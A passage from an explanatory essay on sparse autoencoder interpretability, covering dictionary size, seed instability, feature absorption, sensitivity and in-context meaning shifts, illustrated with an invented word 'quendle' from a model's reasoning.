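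A larger dictionary won't necessarily use its extra features for rare words. Michaud and colleagues consider concepts that vary continuously and so form a curve or surface in activation space, called a feature manifold. When they trained SAEs on points around a circle, the SAEs kept reducing the loss by dividing the circle into smaller arcs, with a feature for each, until they had used dozens. Suppose a concept like this is present on 1% of tokens and one more feature would reduce the loss on those tokens by 0.001. The average loss per token would fall by 0.01 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁵. A new feature for a word that occurs 100 times per billion tokens would reduce it by at most about 10⁻⁷, if missing a concept entirely adds 1 to the loss on a token. Splitting the common concept again would therefore reduce the loss about a hundred times as much.

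In one simulation with a single such manifold, an SAE with 100 million features represented only 3 million different concepts. Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real SAEs behave like this, which depends on the shapes of concepts in real models. When they let the points vary in distance from the centre as well as angle, the extra features soon stopped helping. For now, the frequency threshold is better evidence about what a larger dictionary will contain, but it comes from one model and three dictionary sizes.

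### Why no size gives the right units

If Bricken and colleagues' conjecture held, a researcher could in principle enlarge the dictionary until its features were the model's real units. Leask and colleagues call such units canonical and tested whether SAEs move towards them. A canonical set would be unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no feature divides into simpler ones).

To test completeness, they added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one, one at a time, which they call stitching. If the error falls, the new feature carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. For a pair of GPT-2 SAEs, they could mostly predict the result from the decoder directions. A feature usually helped if its cosine similarity to every feature in the smaller SAE was below 0.7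 (a cosine of 1 means two directions are identical, and 0 means they are at right angles). By this measure, 657 of the 1,536 features in the "make sure" comparison were new. They made similar comparisons across eight GPT-2 SAEs, the largest with 98,304 features, and two for Gemma 2 2B, and concluded that the smaller SAEs were incomplete.

Some of the larger SAE's features closely resembled several features in the smaller one, which suggests they were combinations of those features. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with coloured shapes. A small SAE might have three features for colours and three for shapes, and represent a blue square with "blue" and "square". A larger one might have nine features, one for each combination, and use "blue square" alone. The sparsity penalty favours the nine combined features for the same reason it favoured the single direction (0.6, 0.8) in the earlier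 toy example. The larger dictionary therefore contains compounds, although colour and shape are the simpler units.

They looked for compounds in a real dictionary by training a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 features. The meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It rebuilt the direction of a feature for Albert Einstein from parts that included scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, Germany, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The parts resembled the features that an ordinary SAE of about the same size as the meta-SAE learns from the model's activations. When GPT-4o-mini was given the labels of a feature's parts, it picked that feature's own label out of five options 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing.

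I would not take the parts as a full definition of Einstein, since the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. The 73% is also slightly inflated, because the explainer wrote each part's label after seeing the labels of the features that used it, including the feature GPT-4o-mini later had to identify. But about 85 features used each part on average, so seeing that one label probably helped only a little. Leask and colleagues note that they studied only two models and no very large SAEs. They do not rule out that canonical units exist, but conclude that making the dictionary larger is unlikely to reveal them.

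The Einstein example also shows that a smaller dictionary can work better for an unfamiliar word. "Albert Einstein" is an accurate label, but someone who has never heard the name would learn much more from "scientist", "famous person" and "Germany". Similarly, if a large dictionary has a feature just for "vantage" in its odd sense, an accurate label might only repeat the word. A smaller dictionary might have to represent "vantage" with features for records and inspection, whose examples are mostly about other words. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

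### What another random seed changes

An SAE's weights start as random numbers that depend on a value called the seed. If training only uncovered features that already existed, the seed should make little difference. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their seeds and matched features between them so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner when matched by encoder weights as when matched by decoder weights, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both.

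Two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B with different seeds, each with about 131,000 features, shared only 30% of them. For the much smaller Pythia-160M, with about 33,000 features per SAE, the figure was 42%. Even across nine Pythia SAEs, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. The overlap fell as the dictionary grew, so a larger dictionary also makes the seed matter more.

The features that didn't recur could still have good labels. One of them fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 on detection. Its best available match in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and a vague label about characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose chose this pair to illustrate the contrast, and features shared by more seeds had better labels on average. Still, someone who looked up an abbreviation like this would have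 gotten a clear answer from one SAE and a vague one, or none, from the other, only because the seeds differed.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reply that suitable training gives consistent features. They pair the features of two SAEs in much the same way and take the average absolute cosine similarity:

consistency = (1/n) Σ |cos(a_i, b_i)|

Here a_i and b_i are the decoder directions of the i-th pair. TopK SAEs with 16,384 features scored about 0.80 on Pythia-160M. These SAEs keep a fixed number of the strongest features on each token and set the rest to zero. The researchers had chosen the training settings that gave the highest consistency, so the score supports their claim about what is possible but doesn't show what a typical published SAE would score.

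The 0.80 and the 42% are closer than they look. If half the features in a dictionary recurred exactly and the other half had partners with a similarity of 0.6, the average similarity would be 0.80, but only half the features would count as shared. The dictionaries also differed in size. However, researchers do disagree about which type of SAE is more consistent. Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent than the older type, which uses a ReLU and a sparsity penalty, while Paulo and Belrose found the reverse. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, complain that studies of consistency are hard to compare because they use different dictionary sizes, sparsity levels and training procedures.

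For unfamiliar words, the average matters less than the figure for rare features. Song and colleagues report an average similarity of 0.96 for the features that fired most often but only 0.51 for the rarest group, which fired between 0.1 and 2.4 times per million tokens. That is 100 to 2,400 times per billion, about the frequency at which words were just common enough to get a feature in the Sonnet SAEs. The comparison is rough, because the rarest group had only 127 features and the two models are very different. But it suggests that when a word is barely common enough to get its own feature, retraining may well not produce the same feature again.

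In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and checked every feature of one SAE against the other 95 to see which recurred. They called a feature stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs had a similar one, and unstable if at most 5% did. About 52% were stable and 10% unstable. Training for ten times as long still left about 8% unstable.

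The unstable features fired less often than the stable ones and responded more to spelling and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of unstable features' labels and 11% of stable features' labels, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable from their labels alone with an accuracy of 0.88. The invented strings and rare words that a researcher most wants to look up are likely to activate unstable features.

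An unstable feature is not necessarily noise. Gerasimov and colleagues found that individual unstable features rarely recurred, but together they occupied much the same region of activation space in every run. Two surveyors can likewise describe every point in a field without sharing a direction, if one uses north and east and the other uses northeast and southeast. Two SAEs may divide one region in different ways, and an explainer will then give their features different labels. In an artificial test where some of the true features lay in a shared plane, those features recurred only about 25% of the time, while the rest nearly always did. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that this explains every unstable feature in a real model.

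They also ran the procedure on an untrained GPT-2. Most of the stable features disappeared, although labels could still score well, as in Heap and colleagues' untrained models. Retraining with another seed can therefore reveal a problem that the label's score does not reflect, so it is a useful check for anyone who has the compute.

### One invented word in three dictionaries

Suppose a model that does office work uses the invented word "quendle" for any step it can't undo, as in "Emptying the archive is a quendle, so I'll ask first." The SAEs' training text includes some of the model's reasoning, and "quendle" occurs 500 times per billion tokens, with 300 uses about deleting files and 200 about sending payments. If three SAEs the same sizes as Sonnet's followed the frequency threshold exactly, a researcher might find something like this.

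| Live features | Threshold, per billion tokens | Features that fire on "quendle" | Labels | Examples that contain "quendle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,000 | Several, all for other things | "Warnings", "asking permission", "deleting files" | Few or none |
| 2.7 million | 370 | One for the word | "The made-up word 'quendle'" | All |
| 12 million | 83 | One for each setting | "Deleting files", "sending payments" | All |

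The smallest dictionary is the most informative here because it has no feature for "quendle". It represents the word with features learned from other text, so their labels aren't circular. But the labels are incomplete, because none of them indicates that the step can't be undone. That part of the meaning may be in the reconstruction error.

The middle dictionary isolates the word, which is useful for finding every occurrence, but its label doesn't describe what the word means. The largest dictionary has the most specific labels, but they could easily mislead. Someone who saw only the stronger feature would conclude that a quendle is a deletion if the passage were about files, or a payment if it were about money.

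Real SAEs won't fit this pattern so neatly. The threshold gives even odds at best, and in the larger dictionaries the features for warnings and permission may still fire alongside the one for the word. A researcher who has only a large SAE should look beyond the strongest feature to weaker ones with independent examples. The weaker features may not fire, though, because a specific feature can take over cases that a general one should cover (feature absorption).

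### When two readings really conflict

"Deleting files" and "sending payments" are both kinds of step that can't be undone, so as readings of "quendle" they refine a broader one, just as the eleven San Francisco features refine the original feature. Two labels can also both be right because they describe different parts of one activation, as "blue" and "square" do. Labels conflict only if someone treats each as the meaning of the word and they lead to different answers about the same passage. For example, if one dictionary suggests that "quendle" means "a step that can't be undone" and another suggests "a routine step", the two readings can't both be right about emptying the archive.

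Activations help to separate these cases. The researcher can run two SAEs on the same text and calculate what share of the narrow feature's activations the broad feature also covers:

coverage = (tokens where both fire) / (tokens where the narrow feature fires)

In the "quendle" example, the middle dictionary's feature fires 500 times per billion tokens, and the largest dictionary's file feature fires on 300 of those and nowhere else. The broad feature therefore covers all of the file feature's firings (300/300 = 1), while the file feature covers only some of the broad feature's (300/500 = 0.6). This asymmetry is typical of refinement. If the broad feature covered only 30 of the 300, the coverage would be 0.1, and the two features would probably be tracking different things. The calculation doesn't use labels, so a bad label can't distort it. But it only shows how features relate to one another,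 and someone still has to work out what they respond to.

Agreement between seeds is good evidence that a feature reflects something in the activations and isn't an accident of the starting weights. Choi and colleagues support this with artificial data whose true features they knew. Across many settings and types of SAE, similarity between runs correlated at 0.90 with how well the SAEs recovered the true directions. In the same tests, with all features equally common, a TopK SAE's average similarity to the true directions fell from 0.98 with 3,072 features to 0.18 with 12,288. Choi and colleagues recovered the directions almost perfectly when they replaced the encoder and calculated the best feature strengths separately for each activation. On real models, this raised the consistency of the directions by 17.6% over the average of six types of SAE.

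A feature that every run learns may still not be a basic unit. The penalty that favours "blue square" over "blue" and "square" is the same in every run, so every run may learn the compound. Runs can also disagree about a word that is meaningful. In another artificial test, Song and colleagues gave the SAEs twice as many features as the data contained. The SAEs matched the true features with a similarity of 0.95 but matched one another at only 0.77, because each run could learn any of several good versions of the same feature.

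Agreement between runs is also weak evidence that a label is right. Song and colleagues found that features with similar directions received similar labels in different runs. The labels' similarity was rated 8.3 out of 10 on average for the most similar pairs of features and 1.7 for the least similar. We would hope to see this if the labels were accurate, but circular labels would agree too, since the explainer could misread the same word in the same way every time.

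Labels from dictionaries of different sizes can all depend on a guess about the word if their examples all contain it. Agreement between the labels is stronger evidence when they come from different passages. In the "quendle" case, the smallest dictionary's label "asking permission" comes from text without the word. The researcher could blank out "quendle" in the largest dictionary's examples and ask for new labels. If these also mentioned permission, two sets of passages would support the link between "quendle" and permission, and none of the labels would depend on a guess about the word.

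## What does it show when a feature stays silent on the word?

Suppose the researcher studying "quendle" suspects that it means a step that can't be undone. They find a feature with that label, whose examples are all about familiar things such as formatting a disk, and check whether it fires on "quendle". If it does, they have evidence from a label that isn't circular. If it stays silent, they often can't safely conclude that "quendle" means something else, because a general feature can be silent on a word even when the model represents the general concept there.

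### Why silence can be cheaper

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named this problem feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024) and traced it to the sparsity penalty. A two-feature calculation shows how it works. Let u be the direction for "can't be undone" and v the direction for whatever is particular to "quendle". Both have length 1, and they are at right angles. Since every quendle is a step that can't be undone, the activation is u + v on "quendle" and u on other irreversible steps.

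The obvious dictionary has one feature for u and one for v. But another dictionary rebuilds both activations just as well.

| | Separate features | Absorbing features |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder rows | u and v | u − v and v |
| Decoder columns | u and v | u and u + v |
| Strengths on other irreversible steps | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Strengths on "quendle" | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Total strength on "quendle" | 2 | 1 |

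The general feature does not fire on "quendle" in the second dictionary because its encoder row gives (u − v)·(u + v) = 1 − 1 = 0. The word's own feature then rebuilds u + v by itself. Both dictionaries have zero reconstruction error, so their losses differ only in the penalty, which is lower with absorption. The reduction is smaller in SAEs that require every decoder column to have length 1. The column u + v has length √2, so it must be scaled down, and the word's feature has to fire at √2 to compensate. The total activation then falls from 2 to about 1.41.

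The general feature now fires on steps that can't be undone, except quendles. Its activating examples won't reveal the exception, because they include only passages where it fires. Every example of the feature that does fire on "quendle" contains the word. Absorption therefore stops the general feature, which has independent examples, from firing on "quendle" and leaves the researcher with a feature whose label is circular.

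Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with artificial activations built from four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one occurred only alongside another, the SAE showed absorption. Absorption was sometimes partial. When the general feature's true strength varied a little, the SAE's version of it fired at 0.22 instead of 1 on one example containing both features, and stopped firing when the true strength fell to 0.75. An unexpectedly weak activation can therefore also be a sign of absorption. Training favors absorption in TopK SAEs too, because it lets one SAE feature represent two true features.

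### The feature that missed "short"

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real model using first letters, because the correct answer is known for every word. They prompted Gemma 2 2B for the first letter of a word. For each letter, they also trained a linear probe, which is a simple classifier based on one direction in the activations.

One SAE with about 16,000 features had a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S". Its F1 score, which penalizes both misses and false alarms, was 0.81 out of 1. But it didn't fire on "short", a word the model could spell. A feature for variants of "short" fired instead. That feature's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with a probe's direction for S, about a fifth of the main S feature's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction.

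They then set each feature's strength to zero in turn and measured how much the model's preference for "S" over the other letters fell. Zeroing the "short" feature had by far the largest effect. When they took the S component out of that feature's direction beforehand, zeroing the feature no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore using the information that "short" starts with S, even though the S feature did not fire.

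To measure how common this is, they counted the tokens on which all of a letter's main features were silent, the probe was right, and one other feature clearly had the largest effect on the answer. The absorption rate is:

absorption rate = (absorbed tokens) / (tokens the probe classifies correctly)

Average absorption rates rose with dictionary size and sparsity, to a maximum of about 0.35, according to a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Chanin and colleagues found some absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones.

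They consider these rates an underestimate, because they left out partial absorption and cases where several features absorb together. The method also fails after layer 17 of Gemma, by which point the model has moved the spelling information to another token. But Shi and colleagues point out that the thresholds were set by hand and that there is no estimate of false positives. One threshold is lenient, because the absorbing feature needed a cosine similarity of only 0.025 with the probe. About one in nine random directions would pass that in a space with as many dimensions as Gemma's. The evidence for absorption therefore comes mainly from the tests that removed features.

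First letters are also an unusual concept, and absorption rates for meanings may be quite different. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test to families of concepts and also counts partial absorption. Nobody seems to have measured absorption for words whose meaning was in doubt.

Absorption requires a more specific feature to take over, but that feature doesn't have to be for the word itself. In the largest of the three "quendle" dictionaries, the word activated "deleting files" in some passages and "sending payments" in others. Both features could have absorbed "can't be undone". The general feature would then be silent in both settings, and the researcher would see two seemingly unrelated labels.

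Chanin and colleagues suggest a cheaper version of their test that could help here. For each active feature, it calculates the share of the concept's direction that the feature supplies:

share = (feature's strength × d·p) / (x·p)

Here d is the feature's decoder direction, p is the probe's direction and x is the activation. If x·p is 2 on "quendle", and a feature fires at 12 with d·p = 0.15, the feature contributes 12 × 0.15 = 1.8 of that 2, a share of 90%. The researcher could train the probe on familiar irreversible steps, so that "quendle" would play no part in defining the concept. A high share would mean that the concept's direction is present at the word but the SAE has put it in another feature. It wouldn't show that the model uses the concept there. Chanin and colleagues established such use for "short" by removing features.

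### Does training always lead to absorption?

The proof by Chanin and colleagues covers a whole range of dictionaries, from no absorption (δ = 0) to full absorption (δ = 1). If the general concept occurs alone with probability p₁₀ and together with the specific one with probability p₁₁, the expected penalty is:

p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

This falls steadily as δ rises, while the reconstruction stays perfect. But Shi and colleagues note that the proof compares only the dictionaries in this range and doesn't establish that the best possible dictionary absorbs. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) cites a separate proof that the best possible dictionary does absorb for two nested features, provided the feature strengths are calculated optimally instead of by an encoder.

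Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, reaches a more general result for the same idealised problem. In an optimal dictionary, no feature can fire only when another feature is firing. Separate features for "dog" and "labrador" break this rule, because every labrador is a dog. Absorption removes the conflict by turning "dog" into "dog, but not labrador", so the two features never fire together.

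Dorrell checked the rule on an SAE for GPT-2. Among 3,700 features, no pair broke it on web text of the kind used to train the SAE, but some pairs did on code and on French and German Wikipedia. One feature that fired on French loan words in English text fired widely on French Wikipedia, including every time a feature for "as" or "like" fired. The solution that training found for one kind of text did not work for the others. Someone who applies an SAE trained on web text to a model's strange private reasoning may have the same problem, so features could show a different pattern of silences there than on ordinary text.

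Plascencia's experiment gives a reason to doubt that trained SAEs reach these optima. The data contained 256 known features in 64 dimensions, some of them nested in pairs. None of 200 SAEs recovered all the features, and none merged a nested pair in the way the theory predicts, even when every feature belonged to a pair. Another 3,300 SAEs, trained with a more common method, gave the same result. The original 200 reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but they used features that mostly did not match the true ones. The median true feature's best match had an average cosine similarity between 0.47 and 0.73, depending on the settings, and 10 to 28 times too many features were active.

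I don't think this counts against absorption in language models, where Chanin and colleagues observed it directly. Plascencia used a basic type of SAE, a strict definition of merging, and data in which up to eight features were active at once on average, in only 64 dimensions. The nested features were also much rarer than the others, so the experiment can't separate the effects of nesting and rarity. It does show that we can't use the two-feature calculation to determine whether a particular SAE has absorbed a particular concept. In a dictionary like Plascencia's, silence would mean even less, since most concepts have no feature that clearly represents them.

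General features can also take over from specific ones. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, consider a family of concepts, such as kinds of fruit, in an SAE that pays a fixed price λ for each active feature. If k members of the family are present, giving each its own feature costs kλ. A single feature for the whole family costs λ plus the error from ignoring the differences, which is α² for each member if α measures how far the members depart from the shared direction. The single feature is cheaper when:

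λ > α²k / (k − 1)

With α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 for two members and about 0.31 for five. The formula predicted the switch to within 15% in all 30 synthetic settings that Zhang and colleagues tested. They call this absorption too, although here the specific features are the ones that don't fire. If a feature for "permanent deletion" doesn't fire on "quendle" but a broader one for "risky actions" does, the word may still have the narrower meaning.

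Small dictionaries are prone to a different error, called hedging. An SAE with too few features can reduce its reconstruction error by mixing concepts that often occur together into one feature. A feature for "can't be undone" might then include some of the direction for "deleting files" and fire on a deletion that is easy to reverse. Shi and colleagues report that hedging gets worse as the dictionary gets smaller, whereas absorption generally gets worse as it gets larger. A smaller dictionary can help avoid circular labels and should make a feature's silence more informative, but it may make its firing less informative.

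### How often features miss what they should catch

Absorption is only one reason a feature may be silent. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often features miss relevant text, whatever the reason. They showed a language model 15 passages that activate a feature and had it write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of these new passages that activate it. The test doesn't use a label, so a bad label can't lower the result.

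They applied it to an SAE with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on a standard test of interpretability, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those had 0.2 or less. With only ten passages per feature, some low results could be due to chance. But if every feature had a true sensitivity of 0.9, we would expect only about two of the 1,347 to score 0.5 or less. Poor sensitivity is uncommon among features with good labels, but the standard test does little to reveal it.

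To check whether the new passages were just poor imitations, the researchers had people compare some that failed to activate a feature with that feature's real examples, without knowing which were which. The judges called 79% of the 62 failed passages "indistinguishable" from the examples, close to the 83% for passages that did activate the feature. They called only one of the 62 "unrelated".

Sensitivity was lower in SAEs with more features. It averaged 0.92 to 0.94 in those with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. The decline remained when Tian and colleagues accounted for how often features fire, and they found a similar decline in smaller SAEs of seven designs.

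These figures leave out most of the features that matter for unfamiliar words. To be included, a feature had to have at least 15 activating passages in 2 million tokens, or 7,500 per billion. "Quendle" occurs 500 times per billion tokens, so 2 million tokens would contain it about once. A feature also had to keep firing on at least 90% of its examples after the researchers cut them to ten tokens on either side, which would exclude many features that depend on a definition earlier in the prompt. Together, the two rules removed 51% of the features at the smaller size and 79% at the larger. Rare features may well be less sensitive than the ones that remained, but these figures don't measure that.

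How much a feature's silence should change our beliefs depends on the feature's sensitivity. Let C be the hypothesis that the model represents "can't be undone" at "quendle", and S the event that the general feature is silent there. By Bayes' rule, observing S multiplies the odds of C by P(S | C) / P(S | not C).

A feature is nearly always silent where its concept is absent, so P(S | not C) is close to 1. If its sensitivity is 0.86, P(S | C) is 0.14, and silence turns even odds into odds of about 7 to 1 against the hypothesis. If its sensitivity is 0.2, silence turns even odds into only about 5 to 4 against.

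Even the first of these figures probably overstates how much we can infer from silence on an unfamiliar word. Tian and colleagues tested passages that closely resembled a feature's examples, but "quendle" may resemble none of them. And if another feature has absorbed the concept, the general feature will be silent on "quendle" whether or not the concept is present, so the ratio is about 1 and silence provides no evidence.

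Firing is much stronger evidence than silence. Suppose the feature with a sensitivity of 0.2 fires on one in a thousand tokens where its concept is absent. If it fires on "quendle", the odds in favour of the hypothesis rise by a factor of 0.2/0.001 = 200. Hedging would reduce that factor, but a researcher should still give more weight to one general feature that fires than to several that don't.

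### SAEs designed to absorb less

Several newer designs are meant to discourage absorption. A Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct the activation from a small group of its features, then from a larger group that includes the first, and so on up to the full dictionary. If the smallest group contains a general feature but not the feature for "quendle", it has to represent "quendle" without that specific feature, so training favors having the general feature fire on the word.

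OrtSAE penalises decoder directions that are too similar. In the two-feature calculation, separate features have directions at right angles, while the absorbing directions u and u + v have a cosine similarity of 0.71.

*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced C²R, which is computed over a batch of tokens. For each pair of similar features, it squares each feature's strengths, sums the squares over the batch, takes the square root, and penalises the sum of the two results. For example, a batch might contain 10 quendles and 90 other irreversible steps, with decoder columns of length 1.

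| | Separate features | Absorbing features |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary penalty | 100 + 10 = 110 | 90 + 10√2 ≈ 104 |
| C²R sum | √100 + √10 ≈ 13.2 | √90 + √20 ≈ 14.0 |

The C²R sum favours separate features, unlike the ordinary penalty, which favours absorption. C²R multiplies this sum by the squared cosine similarity of the two features' directions, so it does not affect unrelated features. The proof that C²R discourages absorption depends on a condition that held for 88.1% of the absorbed pairs Jin and colleagues checked.

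They compared these designs with Batch TopK, a common type of SAE that fixes the average number of active features per token. All the SAEs had 65,536 features and used the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. The output score is 1 if replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction leaves the model's predictions unchanged.

| Design | Absorption | Output score | Features that never fire |
|---|---|---|---|
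| Batch TopK | 0.191 | 0.9621 | 0.06% |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.9615 | 4.61% |
| Batch TopK with C²R | 0.066 | 0.9628 | 0.90% |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.9597 | 0.10% |

In Jin and colleagues' results, Matryoshka has a much better absorption score than C²R, although they write that C²R consistently has the best score in this comparison. Their argument for C²R is that it reduces absorption without making the reconstruction worse. Matryoshka makes it only slightly worse, though. Its output score falls short of 1 by 0.0403, about 6% more than Batch TopK's 0.0379. Someone who wants to know what a word means would probably accept that difference for a fivefold reduction in absorption. The difference between C²R and OrtSAE is less certain, because their confidence intervals overlap.

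The ranking was similar on Llama 3 8B, where absorption was 0.147 for Batch TopK, 0.041 with C²R and 0.035 for Matryoshka. C²R did best on Qwen3 8B, but Batch TopK's rate there was only 0.0074, so there was little to improve. Shi and colleagues also cite a benchmark in which absorption got worse for every design except Matryoshka as dictionaries grew from about 4,000 features to 65,000.

All these absorption scores come from the first-letter test, and a design that does well on spelling may still miss meanings. Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity fell with size in seven designs, including Matryoshka SAEs, so Matryoshka features must be missing relevant text for some other reason, or absorbing concepts that the first-letter test doesn't cover. Matryoshka SAEs can also be poor at finding the right features. In one synthetic test that Shi and colleagues describe, a TopK SAE recovered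 99.9% of the true features, while a Matryoshka SAE recovered 0.03%.

I would therefore use a Matryoshka SAE alongside an ordinary one. If a feature for "can't be undone" fires on "quendle" in the Matryoshka SAE but its counterpart in the ordinary SAE does not, absorption is a likely explanation. The difference could also come from the random seed, so the researcher should retrain the ordinary SAE with a few other seeds and check whether the counterpart still fails to fire.

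## Does a label still hold when the model uses a word in a new sense?

Even when a feature fires on an unfamiliar word, its label may be out of date, because the label is fixed while a model can change how it represents a word within a single prompt. Suppose a user's instructions define "ledger" as the list of things the model must not do. If the activation at "ledger" shifts completely to the new meaning, different features will fire, and their labels may be accurate. If it shifts only partly, features for account books will keep firing. A feature's direction may also come to represent something else during a conversation, which would make its label wrong for every word the feature fires on.

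### A puzzle with misleading names

In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) tracked how words changed meaning inside QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. They used Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks with four actions: pick up, put down, stack and unstack. Mystery Blocksworld keeps the rules but gives everything a misleading name. In one version, "attack" means pick up and "feast" means unstack. The prompt states when each action is allowed and what it changes, so a solver can work out what the names mean.

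QwQ solved 96% of ordinary Blocksworld puzzles. It solved only 5% when the actions were renamed "plant", "harvest", "nurture" and "prune", and 47% when they were renamed "illuminate", "silence", "distill" and "divest". The researchers think that words which already belong together are harder to detach from their usual meanings. Legal terms, at 14%, fit this explanation. Cooking terms fit it less well, because at 27% they were slightly above the 25% average for the 14 main namings. Nonsense words such as "flixate" and "grample" reached only 29%, so misleading associations can't be the whole difficulty. Random strings reached 65%, but QwQ recognised that version as Blocksworld, and the researchers left it out of their analysis.

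To see whether the activations changed, the researchers averaged QwQ's activations wherever an action's name occurred in a short stretch of reasoning, then subtracted the average for all the actions to isolate what distinguishes each one. If the model has inferred that "attack" in one version and "plant" in another both mean "pick up", the two resulting vectors should become more similar, even though the words are unrelated. Their similarity did increase, levelling off after about 7,000 tokens of reasoning. The activation at "attack" therefore depended on how far the reasoning had progressed, even though the rules had been in the prompt from the start. The activation at a word like o3's "vantage" might likewise differ between the beginning and end of one chain of thought.

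QwQ's base model, which lacks the reasoning training, showed a similar shift when given QwQ's reasoning as input, so the shift isn't limited to reasoning models.

Kharlapenko and colleagues then tested whether the shift helps the model solve puzzles. They took the vector v for each action from late in successful attempts, and mixed it into the activation h at the same action's name early in new attempts:

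h′ = ⅔h + ⅓v

They rescaled the result to the original length of h. At layer 20, vectors averaged across namings raised accuracy by 1.8 percentage points, and vectors from the same naming raised it by 1.6. Random vectors lowered it by 0.4. The largest gain, 11 points, occurred only for one naming at the best of four layers.

These results weakly support the idea that the shift matters. The average gain was positive in all eight combinations of layer and vector type, but only three gains were statistically significant, and none would remain significant after a standard correction for running eight tests. Subtracting the late vectors lowered accuracy by 2.9 points more than subtracting the wrong actions' vectors. However, in a smaller trial, adding the wrong actions' vectors at later layers helped about as much as adding the right ones.

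Adding random vectors in the first ten layers also improved accuracy. The researchers attribute this to the noise disrupting the words' usual meanings, which had been interfering with the model's reasoning. If so, an SAE on an early layer could show features for attacking and feasting while the model was working on a problem about blocks.

### Do words on a grid take on new meanings?

Kharlapenko and colleagues adapted their method from Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, whose title stands for in-context learning of representations. Park and colleagues placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "milk", on a four-by-four grid. They moved at random from each square to a neighbouring one and wrote down the words they passed. Llama-3.1-8B received only the resulting list. The researchers averaged each word's recent activations to get a vector h_i and measured how far apart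 neighbours were:

E = Σ A_ij ‖h_i − h_j‖²

A_ij is 1 if words i and j are neighbours on the grid and 0 otherwise. As the list grew, E fell, and after 1,400 tokens a two-dimensional plot of the vectors looked like the grid. The model's next-word predictions improved rapidly soon after E reached its minimum. Park and colleagues concluded that a model can reorganise its representations to fit meanings that only the context specifies.

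One reply is that simple copying explains both results. Attention heads are model components that move information from earlier positions to later ones. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes heads that make B more likely after A if B followed A earlier in the text. After "apple bird" appears once, a model with such heads can predict "bird" after the next "apple" without representing a grid.

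Copying could also produce the grid pattern. Induction heads work together with other heads that copy information about each token into the next position. In a random walk the previous word is always a neighbour, so this copying mixes each word's activation with those of its neighbours. Take a simpler case, with ten words in a ring, whose vectors e_i have length 1 and are all at right angles. Mixing in the average of the two neighbours gives:

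h_i = e_i + ½(e_{i−1} + e_{i+1})

Before mixing, every pair of words has a cosine similarity of 0. After mixing, the similarity is 0.67 for neighbours, 0.17 for words two steps apart and 0 for the rest. The vectors now form a map of the ring, although the calculation only added neighbouring vectors.

Experiments on Llama support this account. Disabling the induction heads made the predictions worse but left the grid pattern intact, while disabling the heads that copy the previous token damaged both. The pattern alone is therefore not enough to produce good predictions. Park and colleagues considered and rejected memorisation because accuracy did not rise as it would if the model recalled a word perfectly after seeing it once or twice. But a copying circuit could strengthen more gradually. The copying account still doesn't explain why the grid becomes clear only late in the list, even though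 copying starts at the beginning.

*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four open models, with 4 to 27 billion parameters, can use the pattern once it has formed. When a model only had to continue the list, it usually chose a valid neighbour. When the list was in the user's message and the model had to give the next word in its reply, a few tokens later, it did much worse, even though the pattern in its activations was just as good.

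In a harder task, the prompt contained a random walk followed by several examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the word two squares below it. Accuracy reached only about 40% on the four-by-four grid. When the prompt stated the words' coordinates, some models scored over 75%, so the rule was not the main obstacle. Lepori and colleagues call the patterns largely "inert", meaning that a researcher can detect them but they play no part in the model's response. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, reasoning models from 2025, did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids.

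A feature could therefore fire for a word's new sense and have an accurate label even if the model doesn't use that sense. QwQ may have had more success because it used thousands of tokens to work through the rules, but its gains from steering were too small to be conclusive.

### The old meaning stays

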